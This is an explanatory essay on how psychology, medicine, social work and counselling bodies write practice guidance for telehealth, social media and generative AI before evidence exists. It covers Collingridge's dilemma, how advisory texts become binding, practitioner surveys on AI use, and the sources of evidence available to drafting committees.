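# How professional bodies write practice standards for technologies they cannot yet evaluate

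## Who writes professional rules, and why they come before the evidence

Professional bodies set expectations for a profession, including what a competent member must know and what conduct can lead to the loss of a licence. Since about 2000, the bodies responsible for psychology, medicine and social work have had to extend those expectations to telehealth (health care delivered at a distance), then to social media, and lately to chatbots that run on generative AI. Practitioners usually began using each technology before researchers had found out how it affected patients and clients, and the bodies issued guidance without waiting for that evidence. Their documents have many names, but the term "practice guidance" covers them all, binding or not.

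### The bodies

A membership association consists of practitioners who chose to join it. Examples include the American Psychological Association (APA), the American Medical Association (AMA) and the National Association of Social Workers (NASW). Members or their delegates vote on policy. The AMA's delegates voted on AI policy in June 2026, as Physicians Practice reported in *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). An association can censure or expel a member, but expulsion does not in itself end the member's right to practise.

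That right comes from a licensing board, a state agency that grants, limits and removes it. Because every American state has its own boards, the boards of each profession have formed a federation: the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB), which also includes Canadian boards, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) and the Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB). The federations do not license or discipline anyone. The FSMB's House of Delegates, which votes on its policies, has members from each of the country's 70 medical and osteopathic boards, according to FSMB (2024). FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium* describes the policies as a way to guide the boards and make them more consistent with one another.

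Accreditors approve training programmes. The Council on Social Work Education (CSWE) does this for social work degrees, and the Liaison Committee on Medical Education does it for American medical schools. In psychology, APA runs its own accrediting commission, so it is both a professional association and an accreditor. An accreditor can change what students learn about a technology, but it has no authority over practitioners who have already qualified.

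These organisations often write standards together. NASW, ASWB, CSWE and the Clinical Social Work Association formed a task force that produced one set of technology standards for the whole profession (ASWB, *Technology and social work regulation resources*). In medicine, the FSMB adopted its own social media guidelines in April 2012 (Newswise, *New FSMB Policy Addresses Appropriate Use of Social Media by Physicians*, 2012). A year later, it published a paper on online conduct with the American College of Physicians, an association of internists (Medical Xpress, *ACP and FSMB encourage doctors to 'pause before posting'*, 2013).

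Australia shows most clearly why it matters which body writes the rules, because its psychologists now have two codes. The International Association of Applied Psychology (IAAP) explains that the Psychology Board of Australia regulates every psychologist in the country under a code that took effect on 1 December 2025, while the Australian Psychological Society governs only its own members under an older code. In New South Wales, the council that hears complaints applies the board's code to any conduct since that date, according to HPCA's *The new Code of conduct for psychologists* (2026).

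### The documents, and who can enforce them

A code of ethics is an association's general statement of what its members owe to clients, colleagues and the public, and it usually mixes ideals with rules. In the edition now in force, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), the general principles are aspirational and only the specific ethical standards are enforceable. The draft of its successor, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), keeps that division and states who may act on a breach. APA's Ethics Committee can open a case against a member. A licensing board that has written the code into its own rules can punish any psychologist it licenses, whether or not they belong to APA, and APA has no control over how the board interprets it. The AMA calls its principles of medical ethics "not laws, but standards of conduct" and supplements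 them with opinions on particular subjects. In 2016 it adopted an opinion on telemedicine, the usual word for telehealth when physicians provide it. AMA's *Ethical practice in telemedicine* (2022) contains that opinion and the reports behind it.

A document's label is weak evidence of its force, because some professional bodies use "standard" and "guideline" more loosely than APA does. In APA's *Standards and Guidelines*, a standard is mandatory and may come with a means of enforcement, whereas a guideline recommends conduct and is "aspirational in intent". APA's *Guidelines for the Practice of Telepsychology* (2013), on psychological services delivered through telecommunications, is advisory, and APA's Ethics Committee cannot charge anyone with breaching it. The social work task force called its text "standards", yet ASWB presents it as something for social workers "to use as a guide in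 their practice". APA's text on AI for psychologists in health care, which Currier lists under June 2025 in *Ethics, Info, Tech*, uses a third term in its title, "ethical guidance".

A model policy is a text that a federation offers to its member boards, which may adopt, alter or ignore it. FSMB's *Model Guidelines for the Appropriate Use of the Internet in Medical Practice* (2002) has the placeholder "(name of board)" wherever a state would insert the name of its own agency. The FSMB replaced that text with its *Model Policy for the Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies* (2014), and then with *The Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine* (2022). None of the three bound physicians in a state until that state acted on it.

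Health advisories are shorter and quicker to issue. APA published one in May 2023 on adolescents' use of social media, with recommendations for parents, teachers, technology companies and legislators as well as psychologists. Nobody can enforce an advisory, and the profession has no authority over most of the people it addresses.

The standard of care is different in kind because it is a legal measure, based on what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done. Courts apply it in negligence suits, and licensing boards apply it in disciplinary cases. FSMB warned in 2022 that boards may sanction a practitioner who falls short of it while using telemedicine. The American Law Institute, a private body that drafts restatements of the law for courts, now defines it for medicine as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances.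 epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025) adds that the institute has moved away from relying strictly on customary practice, and that each state decides how much of the change to adopt. Custom is a poor guide to a technology that few colleagues have used, which is one reason advisory texts can carry more weight than their authors intended.

### What "cannot yet evaluate" means

A committee that cannot yet evaluate a technology may lack any of four things, each of which would have to be supplied in a different way.

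A professional body may have no outcome studies to draw on when it writes a standard. In 2013, the APA conceded that research might not exist for some of the technologies psychologists were using, and advised them to tell clients so. Time and research funding can close this kind of gap.

In other cases studies exist, but they tested a version that has since been replaced. Waiting longer does not help much, because each new study also becomes outdated. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia, a Canadian regulator, gave the evolving nature of AI as its reason for issuing interim guidance instead of a practice standard, according to CPSBC's *New Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine interim guidance posted* (2024). Even basic descriptions of the technology go out of date. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence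 into Clinical Practice* (2024) puts the largest language model at about 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which was the size of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020.

A third possibility is that the evidence exists and the developer has it. FSMB expects physicians to know about an AI tool's design and the data it was trained on. But the federation says that state boards regulate only the physicians who use the tools, not the tools themselves. It could only declare an interest in helping other agencies, and developers it called responsible, promote disclosure of training data. Physicians therefore have a duty to understand something that neither they nor their boards can make a developer reveal. A professional body cannot close this gap by itself, though a legislature or the developer could.

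Finally, there may be no agreed measure of harm. APA's draft code defines harm as "the intentional or unintentional act of maltreatment" and excludes perceived negative outcomes of a psychologist's professional decisions. FSMB, writing about physicians who rely too heavily on AI, counts misdiagnosis, dependence and loss of skill among the "real harms". Suppose a psychologist recommends a chatbot for use between sessions, and the client comes to depend on it. This is probably not harm under APA's draft, since nobody maltreated the client, but it probably is under FSMB's approach, if that approach extends from physicians to clients. Two careful studies of the same chatbot could reach opposite conclusions about its safety just because they defined harm differently, and a larger sample would not resolve the disagreement. The draft's wording may change, since APA's task force began revising it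 after it drew more than 2,650 comments (Society of Addiction Psychology, 2025).

The FSMB issued guidance on AI before it set up a group to review the research. Its delegates adopted the AI report in April 2024. In May 2026 the federation set up a workgroup whose tasks include assessing "relevant research on clinical safety and efficacy", according to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026). The new group is to concentrate on tools that work with little or no physician supervision, whereas the 2024 report mostly concerned tools that assist a physician, so its review is not simply a late check on the earlier guidance.

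### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, made a general argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this order is hard to avoid. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the steps. To avoid a technology's harm, people must know about it and be able to change the technology. Early in its life they can change it but do not know enough to say how. Later they know, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the motor car. Its design would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Once the pollution was obvious, too much else had come to depend on cars.

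Late control is difficult partly because other technologies develop around the first one. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that a technology also gathers constituencies that acquire an interest in keeping it. Telemedicine gained such a constituency very quickly. FSMB reported that visits rose by more than 2,000 per cent in the first six months of the COVID-19 emergency in the United States, and that patients and physicians now expected them to continue.

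Professional bodies regulate how their members use a technology rather than how it is designed, so they face a modified form of the dilemma. A medical board can decide what physicians may do over a video platform, but it cannot redesign the platform. Banning a practice causes little disruption while few people rely on it, but a great deal once patients have arranged their care around it.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone cheaply. Croy objects that this advice still depends on prediction, because correctability costs money and someone who knows nothing about the coming mistakes cannot say how much is worth spending on it. The objection seems weaker for written rules than for machines, since a professional body knows roughly what it takes to amend a document. But the body cannot estimate in advance how much damage a mistaken rule will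 do before anyone notices.

Croy's other objection, that ignorance comes in degrees, is more useful here. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone could have said about the car in 1908, because they could reason from the earlier case. Similarly, much of what physicians know about examining and advising patients carries over to video consultations. A committee drafting standards for a chatbot that talks to patients with no clinician present has much less to reason from. The dilemma is therefore most severe for technologies that least resemble what the profession already does.

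### Main documents, 2002 to 2026

| Date | Profession | Body | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | Medicine | FSMB | Model Guidelines for the Appropriate Use of the Internet in Medical Practice | Telehealth |
| 2005 | Social work | NASW and ASWB | Standards for Technology and Social Work Practice | Technology in general |
| November 2010 | Medicine | AMA | Professionalism in the Use of Social Media | Social media |
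| April 2012 | Medicine | FSMB | Model policy guidelines on physicians' use of social media and networking sites | Social media |
| April 2013 | Medicine | American College of Physicians and FSMB | Online Medical Professionalism | Social media |
| July 2013 | Psychology | APA, ASPPB and the APA Insurance Trust | Guidelines for the Practice of Telepsychology | Telehealth |
| April 2014 | Medicine | FSMB | Model Policy for the Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies | Telehealth |
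| 2015 | Social work | ASWB | Model Regulatory Standards for Technology and Social Work Practice | Technology in general |
| June 2016 | Medicine | AMA | Ethical Practice in Telemedicine | Telehealth |
| 2017 | Social work | NASW, ASWB, CSWE and the Clinical Social Work Association | Standards for Technology in Social Work Practice | Technology in general |
| April 2019 | Medicine | FSMB | Social Media and Electronic Communications | Social media |
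| October 2020 | Psychology | ASPPB | Guidelines for the Use of Social Media by Psychologists in Practice and by Psychology Regulatory Bodies | Social media |
| October 2021 | Psychology | APA | Guidelines for the Optimal Use of Social Media in Professional Psychological Practice | Social media |
| April 2022 | Medicine | FSMB | The Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine | Telehealth |
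| May 2023 | Psychology | APA | Health Advisory on Social Media Use in Adolescence | Social media |
| April 2024 | Medicine | FSMB | Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice | AI |
| August 2024 | Psychology | APA | Guidelines for the Practice of Telepsychology (revised) | Telehealth |
| December 2024 | Psychology | APA | Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct (draft) | Technology in general |
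| June 2025 | Psychology | APA | Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being (health advisory) | AI |
| June 2025 | Psychology | APA | Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology | AI |
| November 2025 | Psychology | APA | Health advisory on generative AI chatbots and wellness applications | AI |
| May 2026 | Medicine | FSMB | Announcement of the Workgroup on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Medicine | AI |
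| June 2026 | Medicine | AMA | House of Delegates policies on AI | AI |

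## Deciding when to speak and in what form

Collingridge's advice to prefer mistakes that are quick to find and easy to undo also applies to documents. A professional body can't control how fast a technology spreads, but it can decide how firmly to commit itself, from saying nothing to rewriting its code of ethics. More authoritative documents generally take longer to produce and are harder to withdraw. The times in the table come from single cases, not averages.

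| Choice | Time in one case | Authority | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Ten years from a legislature's question about online practice to a rule (California psychologists) | None, though general duties still apply | Practitioners form their own habits first |
| Commission research | Eight months from a survey's first responses to its report; outcome studies take longer | None until a body acts on the findings | The product changes before the results arrive |
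| Issue a health advisory | Two on AI within six months (APA) | None | Most of the people it addresses owe the profession nothing |
| Let a committee publish guidance | Eleven months from first discussion to text (a division of APA) | Whatever respect the committee commands | Readers mistake its status |
| Adopt a guideline by vote | Years; APA had no formal guideline on AI in September 2026 | Official but advisory | It arrives late, and others then treat it as a rule |
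| Amend the ethics code | About three years planned for counsellors; about eight so far for psychologists | Enforceable against members, and against licensees where a board adopts it | The technology changes during the drafting |

### What psychologists and counsellors chose for AI

Generative AI is a good case for comparing these forms because several bodies had to respond to the same products at about the same time. APA began with the quicker forms. Its June 2025 ethical guidance for psychologists who provide health services came from an expert advisory committee and did not go through the full guideline process. APA also issued two health advisories on AI that year, the second about chatbots.

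In the full process, specialists draft a guideline and APA's Council of Representatives votes on it. This is slower because APA also generally expects the drafters to review the empirical literature thoroughly, both to show that the guideline is needed and to justify each statement in it. For a technology with hardly any literature, this is close to a requirement to wait. The telepsychology task force dealt with the problem in 2013 by conceding that it had not done the customary comprehensive review. An advisory committee avoids the problem, but its text lacks the standing that a Council vote would have given it.

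Smaller groups can also move quickly if they are careful about what they call the result. The board of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of APA, discussed AI in October 2025. Its president appointed a work group in 2026, and the group's report came out that September. Near the start of *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026) state that the text is "not APA policy and not a practice guideline". Their reason for publishing anyway amounts to Collingridge's dilemma at the scale of a single office. They argue that psychologists need not wait for definitive standards to act responsibly, and should assess a tool before it becomes embedded, since "a tool is far easier to decline than to remove".

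The label is clear, but some of the wording conflicts with it. Cooper and colleagues call removing identifying details from patient data "the minimum standard" and checking AI output for cultural and discriminatory assumptions "a professional obligation rather than an optional refinement". A psychologist who skips the opening summary will find the language of an enforceable rule in a document that nobody can enforce. Psychologists also have no official text to check it against, because APA, according to the same report, "lacks formal guidelines for AI use" and has only a brief advisory and a guidance document. Cooper and colleagues wrote this almost four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

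The ethics code changes even more slowly. APA last revised it comprehensively in 2002 and has since made only limited amendments, effective in 2010 and 2017. According to an article in *Psychotherapy Bulletin*, the present task force received its charge in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. It circulated its *Initial Draft Principles* in 2020 and a fuller draft in December 2024. In the fuller draft, the drafters listed artificial intelligence among the areas the code covers and gave technology its own section of enforceable standards. In one of the principles, which are unenforceable, they also asked psychologists to contribute their expertise where technologies such as conversational AI might affect people unjustly.

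After that the revision slowed. According to the Society of Addiction Psychology, 66 groups and many individuals commented on the draft, and in August 2025 the task force expected to finish reviewing the comments by early 2026 and then publish a new draft for another round of comments. The task force was meeting every two weeks, IAAP reported. The code was still a draft a year later, when APA's convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*, listed a session on 6 August 2026 for task force members to discuss the "current draft" and the main issues from a comment period that had closed 17 months earlier. Once the Ethics Committee settles on a final text, the Council must still vote to adopt it, according to APA's call for nominations to the *APA Ethics Code Task Force*.

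Psychologists therefore remain under the 2017 code, which still covers their use of AI. Cooper and colleagues read it as making the psychologist responsible for a clinical decision whatever software informed it, which seems right. But the code lacks detail, for instance on when a client must be told that software is drafting the notes. APA could in principle have made a narrow amendment on AI, as it did on other subjects in 2010 and 2017, but a narrower amendment would have gone out of date sooner.

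The American Counseling Association is trying to avoid this trade-off by splitting its code in two. *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), from the National Board for Certified Counselors, describes the plan. The code becomes shorter and covers only matters that seldom change. AI, record keeping and emerging technologies move to separate guidelines that "can be changed nimbly", according to Lynn Linde, the association's chief of professional practice. Even so, the shorter code has taken some time. A committee reviewed the old code in 2023 and 2024, a task force with ten subgroups began redrafting in January 2025, and public comment was planned for March and April 2026. The association scheduled the final version for autumn 2026, according to the website for its *ACA Code of Ethics*.

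Putting the AI provisions in guidelines rather than in the association's code looks sensible for a technology that changes every few months. But a licensing board that adopts the code into its own rules does not automatically adopt the guidelines. The AI provisions could therefore have the least force, even though AI is where counsellors are most unsure what to do.

### What waiting cost social workers

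Social work offers the best evidence of what practitioners do in the meantime. NASW's resource page, *AI and Social Work*, has a tip sheet with eight ethical considerations, recorded discussions, and a set of standards for clinical social workers that deals with AI's effects on privacy, client autonomy and bias. In February 2025, NASW urged social workers to press for a congressional commission on AI. But the profession still lacked general guidance on how to apply NASW's code of ethics to the tools its members were using.

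Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin then surveyed social workers about their use of AI. NASW, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Defense distributed the questionnaire between October 2025 and February 2026, and 1,179 social workers from all 50 states completed it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63.5 per cent had used AI in their current role and 36.2 per cent had not. Use was highest in policy work (84.7 per cent) and academia (84.3 per cent), but 59.8 per cent of those practising psychotherapy had also used it.

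Respondents used AI mostly for paperwork, with 32.5 per cent using it for correspondence and reports and 29.1 per cent for clinical documentation. Fewer used it in treatment, with 12.0 per cent using it to generate interventions for clients and 4.7 per cent to assess clients' mental health. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products were by far the most common tools, at 44.7 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for products made for human services. These figures do not show how many people put client information into a general-purpose chatbot, which is probably what a drafting committee would most want to know.

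When asked what would help them bring AI into their work, 66.8 per cent of respondents chose clear guidelines on its ethical use, more than chose any other option. Better privacy and security for client data came next at 55.5 per cent, followed by training at 53.4 per cent. NASW's press release, *National Survey Finds Most Social Workers Already Using Artificial Intelligence*, overstated the first result by reporting that two-thirds of respondents said guidelines were the profession's "most pressing need". Respondents could choose several options, so the 66.8 per cent includes people who wanted something else more.

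There are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. The sample was not random, and people with strong feelings about AI in either direction were probably more likely to answer, so 63.5 per cent is a poor estimate of the national rate. The researchers also refined their recommendations with NASW, the body that would write the guidance they recommended. The finding that AI had reached every area of practice the researchers asked about is much more reliable, because it requires only some users in each area.

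More guidance would not have resolved every problem. Of the respondents who described their role in workplace decisions about AI, 42.1 per cent had none, and NASW adds that some social workers may not know that the systems they use have AI built in. A duty to choose tools carefully does little for social workers whose employers have already chosen the tools. Among respondents, 44 per cent agreed that AI was a negative development for social work, while about 32 per cent disagreed. Many of the 407 people who left a final comment objected to AI on principle, sometimes because of the water and energy that data centres consume, and guidelines on consent or record keeping would not answer those objections.

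A smaller survey suggests that employers had not filled the gap. Researchers at the University at Buffalo questioned 103 social workers with advanced degrees. The university's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026) says the "vast majority" reported little guidance and few policies on AI from their employer or agency. It also contrasts the speed of the technology with the slower response of NASW and the accreditor CSWE. The sample is too small to support a national estimate, but the complaint matches what the Texas researchers heard from a group more than ten times as large.

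The workgroup revising NASW's code of ethics is now recommending that the association develop supplemental guidance on applying the code to AI, though NASW has not yet produced it. Like the counsellors, NASW would keep its code fairly stable and put the material more likely to change in the guidance.

During the delay, many social workers had to decide for themselves what to do with AI and client records, and most of those surveyed wanted help. But neither group of researchers measured whether clients came to harm, or whether social workers who had guidance handled AI better than those who did not. The surveys therefore do not show how much earlier guidance would have helped.

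The case for waiting is also stronger than these numbers suggest. Social workers already had duties of confidentiality and informed consent, which still applied when the software changed. Katie McClain-Meeder, one of the Buffalo researchers, said that people were "having a hard time determining how it aligns with established guidelines". Worked examples might solve that problem of interpretation without any new duty. Her colleague Alexander Rubin expects that it "will take time to figure out the best role for AI".

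Doing research first can also improve what a body eventually writes. In the Texas sample, about six times as many people used AI for clinical documentation as for assessing clients' mental health, so advice on note-taking would be relevant to far more of them. A committee writing in early 2023 could only have guessed this. Social Work England, the regulator, chose to commission research on AI before deciding on guidance.

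This defence works only if the body uses the time to learn something. The Texas survey opened almost three years after ChatGPT's release, but researchers could have carried out the same design within the first year. The body could also have issued a short advisory without preventing the research, telling social workers to keep identifiable client information out of general-purpose chatbots while the survey was under way.

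### How advice becomes binding

The better argument for caution is that others may come to treat advice as binding. In 2013 APA stated that its telepsychology guidelines were "not intended to take precedence over the judgment of psychologists". But such a disclaimer covers only APA's own use of the guidelines. Other organisations can still cite them, copy them or judge a psychologist against them.

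Guidance often starts to be treated as a standard when others cite it. Borah and colleagues offer APA's June 2025 guidance on AI as an example for NASW and see in it a trend toward "formalized, profession-specific AI standards", though in APA's own terms it is not a standard. Cooper and colleagues cite the same guidance alongside the enforceable ethics code to support their point that psychologists remain accountable when they use AI. Neither use is improper, and the guidance may well be sound, but each citation makes a committee's advice look a little more like the profession's settled view.

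Licensing boards can go further and turn guidelines into rules. California's psychology board considered APA's telepsychology guidelines on 24 October 2013, twelve weeks after APA's Council approved them. Andrew Harlem, who chaired the committee on emerging issues, reported that practitioners and consumers did not know what was acceptable in telepsychology or what training it required. The California Board of Psychology's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2013) record that members voted 8–0 to accept the committee's report, including its recommendation to link to the guidelines from the board's website. They did not adopt the guidelines as a rule. The committee thought it more prudent to wait for the model regulatory language that ASPPB, the federation of psychology boards, was preparing than to have the board draft its own.

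Four months later the board's president, Michael Erickson, asked what to do if a psychologist inquired about telepsychology. Harlem replied that without any regulatory language, the board could only direct people to the guidelines. He added that a psychologist could still commit unprofessional conduct in telepsychology, because it fell within the board's jurisdiction like any other practice of psychology. The California Board of Psychology's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2014) record both answers, along with a reminder that the guidelines were aspirational. The law had not changed, but a psychologist who asked the regulator how to stay out of trouble would now have been referred to APA's advisory text.

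The binding rule took much longer. California's legislature first asked about online practice in 2011. In March 2015 a committee of the California Board of Psychology identified informed consent, competence and the disposal of data as the subjects a rule should cover (California Board of Psychology, *Telepsychology Committee Report and Consideration of Draft Regulatory Language*, 2015), and in 2016 the board committed itself to writing regulations. The board's *Standards of Practice for Telehealth Regulation Advisory* explains that the drafters considered both APA's guidelines and ASPPB's principles. By the hearing date in September 2020, the pandemic had made remote therapy ordinary, and the board cited the pandemic in asking for the rule to take effect early (California Board of Psychology, *Standards of Practice for Telehealth*). The rule came into force on 10 August 2021, eight years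 after APA's vote.

In 2013, APA wrote that psychologists "strive to take reasonable steps to ensure their competence" with the technologies they use. California turned this advice into a condition of practising by telehealth. Trying to be competent is no longer enough, because the licensee must be "competent to deliver such services", with the knowledge and skills that the chosen technology requires.

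A board that borrows from a guideline also edits it, and the original drafters have no say in what it leaves out. California's rule lists what a client must be told before consenting, including risks to confidentiality, possible interruptions and insurance coverage, but it omits APA's advice to disclose missing evidence. At most, a general clause about foreseeable differences between remote and in-person care covers that advice. The client must also be told how the psychologist stores data, but the rule does not list the disposal of data, one of the committee's three concerns in 2015, as a separate condition.

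A board can bring a disciplinary case without waiting for a rule, but to accuse a psychologist of falling below the standard of care, it needs some account of that standard. On 23 October 2013, the day before California's vote, a committee of Arizona's psychology board noted that APA's guidelines "could provide direction for enforcing standard of care". The Arizona Board of Psychologist Examiners' *Telepractice Committee Regular Session Minutes* (2013) show that members wanted something soon because a state law would require insurers to pay for telemedicine in rural areas from January 2015. The committee discussed drafting a policy statement while it was still evaluating the literature on whether telepractice worked, and thought that APA's guidelines might be the best place to begin. The minutes are evidence that the committee intended the guidelines to be used in enforcement, but they do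 not mention a psychologist whom the board had disciplined on that basis.

Courts can reach a similar result in a negligence suit. The client usually has to call an expert witness on the standard of care, and the expert may cite a published guideline in support. The other side can respond by reading out the disclaimer. The judge or jury may give the guideline little weight, and departing from it does not prove negligence. With a new technology, though, a national association's advice may be the only written guidance.

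APA's draft ethics code could strengthen this effect. Many of its standards depend on what is "reasonable", which it defines as the "prevailing professional judgment of psychologists engaged in similar activities". It also says that psychologists may consider guidelines adopted by professional organisations when applying the code. If a licensing board adopted such a code and had to decide whether a psychologist used an AI tool reasonably, few psychologists might have used the tool long enough for any judgment to prevail. The board would then have good reason to consult whatever guidance existed. The draft states that a breach of the code does not by itself decide legal liability, but this wording leaves room for the breach to count as evidence.

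Insurers and employers can make advice binding by contract, without any finding by a court or board. A liability insurer can ask applicants whether they follow a guideline, and a clinic can write one into its policies. Insurers also have an interest in what the guidelines contain, and the APA Insurance Trust was one of the three organisations behind the 2013 telepsychology guidelines. Companies that manage care already pass on rules from licensing boards. Optum, for example, posts on its San Diego website the telehealth rule in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Order of Adoption*, which covers clinical social workers, counsellors and family therapists. That rule was already binding, but a company could pass on an advisory text in the same way, and a therapist who wanted the company's referrals would have little choice but to follow it.

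APA has since tried to strengthen its disclaimer by adding to its revised telepsychology guidelines, dated August 2024, that guidelines "are not intended to guide regulatory action". That same month, California's board voted to issue a one-page document linking to APA's telehealth guidelines. The resulting *Telehealth Best Practice Reference Document* lists them alongside the board's advisory on its own binding rule. A psychologist who receives both texts from the agency that controls the licence may reasonably treat both as expectations, even though a reference sheet is arguably not regulatory action and the board was helping psychologists find good advice.

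This makes an early advisory text harder to reverse than it seems. APA set its 2013 guidelines to expire after ten years so that any mistakes in them would not last indefinitely. California's rule, which drew on those guidelines, has no expiry date, and changing it requires a new rulemaking. The board began one with its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025).

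## Finding evidence, and handling who pays for it

A professional body's drafters need evidence to base their guidance on, and waiting for studies to accumulate does not guarantee that they will have it, because somebody still has to find, compare and weigh the studies. APA's working group could draw on 25 years of studies for the revised *APA Guidelines for the Practice of Telepsychology* (2024), but it conceded, as the 2013 task force had, that it had not done the customary comprehensive review.

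Most committees piece together what they can from several suppliers, whose funding partly determines what they look for.

| Supplier | What it can show | What it leaves out | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic trials | Whether a tool changed outcomes compared with an alternative | Later versions of the tool, and people unlike those in the trial | Governments and universities, sometimes the tool's maker |
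| Practitioner surveys | What practitioners use, notice and worry about | Whether clients got better or worse | The association that runs the survey |
| Complaints and disciplinary cases | How a particular failure happened | How common the failure is | Licensing boards, mostly from licence fees |
| Insurers' claims | Which failures cost money, and how much | Harm that nobody sues over | Practitioners, through their premiums |
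| Regulators of products | What the law made a manufacturer prove or disclose | Products outside the regulator's remit | Taxpayers and industry fees |
| Technology companies | How people use the product, and which version | What happened to users afterwards, and whatever the company withholds | The company |

### What each supplier can offer

Randomised trials give the strongest evidence of a tool's effects because chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. But trials take years and are expensive. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024 (Matias and Epps, 2025, *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*). Generative chatbots have been tested in trials for only a few years, compared with decades for telehealth.

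Other research designs are faster, though they answer narrower questions. In written answers to senators on behalf of APA, Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, gave the highest research priority to studies that follow children and adolescents for many years, which no drafting committee can wait for. He also proposed giving chatbots clinical descriptions that differ only in the patient's race or gender, to find out whether the advice changes. Researchers could probably finish such an audit in weeks and repeat it for every new model. A committee would learn what a chatbot recommends, but not whether patients follow the recommendation or what happens to them if they do.

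Complaints and disciplinary cases provide detail that trials usually lack. A board's file may record what the practitioner knew, what the client agreed to and what went wrong. But a case begins only if someone notices a problem and reports it. A client whose therapist pasted session notes into a public chatbot may never find out. Boards also rarely know how many practitioners did the same thing without incident, so they cannot calculate a rate from complaints.

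When no licensed person is involved, professional bodies have to rely on lawsuits for evidence instead. In February 2025 APA's chief executive, Arthur C. Evans Jr., warned a Federal Trade Commission panel that chatbots posing as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that he cited court cases involving two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters. Two cases are enough to show that a teenager can meet a chatbot calling itself a psychologist, but not how many users come to harm. Whether the chatbot caused the harm in either case was a matter for the court.

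Insurers can calculate a rate more easily because they know how many practitioners they cover. But claims arrive late, and insurers have commercial reasons not to publish them. One solution is to put an insurer on the committee. The APA Insurance Trust had two of the ten seats on the 2013 telepsychology task force, and APA and ASPPB had four each. All three organisations paid towards its meetings. An insurer knows what leads to lawsuits, but it has an interest in advice that prevents them, which may not be the advice that helps clients most. For example, refusing to treat high-risk clients by video would protect the practitioner but leave some clients without care.

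Unlike any professional body, a regulator of medical products can demand evidence before a product goes on sale, but only for the products it reviews. Among psychiatrists who answered a survey in early 2026, 77 per cent wanted AI mental health apps to require clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026).

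The companies have the records that would help most. Matias and Epps write that OpenAI's researchers have reportedly developed ways to identify users who may be in mental distress. Records of these users, combined with the total number of users, could show how often people in distress turn to the chatbot and how it responds to them. Outsiders can test the chatbot with invented conversations but cannot count the real ones.

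### What APA's surveys measure

A professional body's first evidence is often a survey, because it can question its own members without anyone's permission. In September 2025 APA surveyed 1,742 psychologists, 56 per cent of whom had used AI for work in the past year. This is good evidence that guidance on AI would have an audience, but it doesn't show how those psychologists' clients fared compared with other psychologists' clients.

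APA next surveyed psychologists about patients' use of chatbots. In April 2026 it invited a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed psychologists, and 1,242 took part. APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* puts the completion rate at 6.3 per cent. Random selection protects against bias in who is invited but not in who responds, so strong feelings may have skewed this sample, as they may have skewed the Texas survey of social workers.

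The survey's percentages are shares of psychologists, not patients, and are easy to misread. Thirty-six per cent of psychologists reported patients who were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15 per cent reported patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions. If every psychologist saw 50 patients, and each of the 15 per cent had seen one such patient, the rate among patients would be three in a thousand. If each had seen five, it would be fifteen in a thousand. APA's release gives no patient counts, so readers cannot tell which is closer.

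Even a count would not identify the cause, since someone whose delusions are getting worse may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness. The favourable answers are just as hard to interpret. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68 per cent said patients felt supported or validated. That might be a benefit, or it might be how the harm occurs, since 97 per cent of all respondents thought chatbots may reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs. But those respondents agreed only that chatbots "may" do this, which is a weak claim.

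The respondents, all psychologists, also have a stake in the subject because some people use chatbots instead of seeing a psychologist. Only 24 per cent thought that patients would one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals. The majority may well be right, but patients would be better judges of their own preferences.

Psychiatrists were divided in the American Psychiatric Association survey, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Forty per cent thought AI-assisted treatment was riskier than traditional approaches, 38 per cent thought it would make professionals more effective, and 23 per cent were unsure. Asking more psychiatrists would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't show who is right. The answers about training are more useful to a drafting committee, because practitioners' own experience is relevant evidence on that subject. Eighty per cent were very or moderately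 concerned that mental health professionals lacked adequate training in AI.

### Grading evidence and falling back on experts

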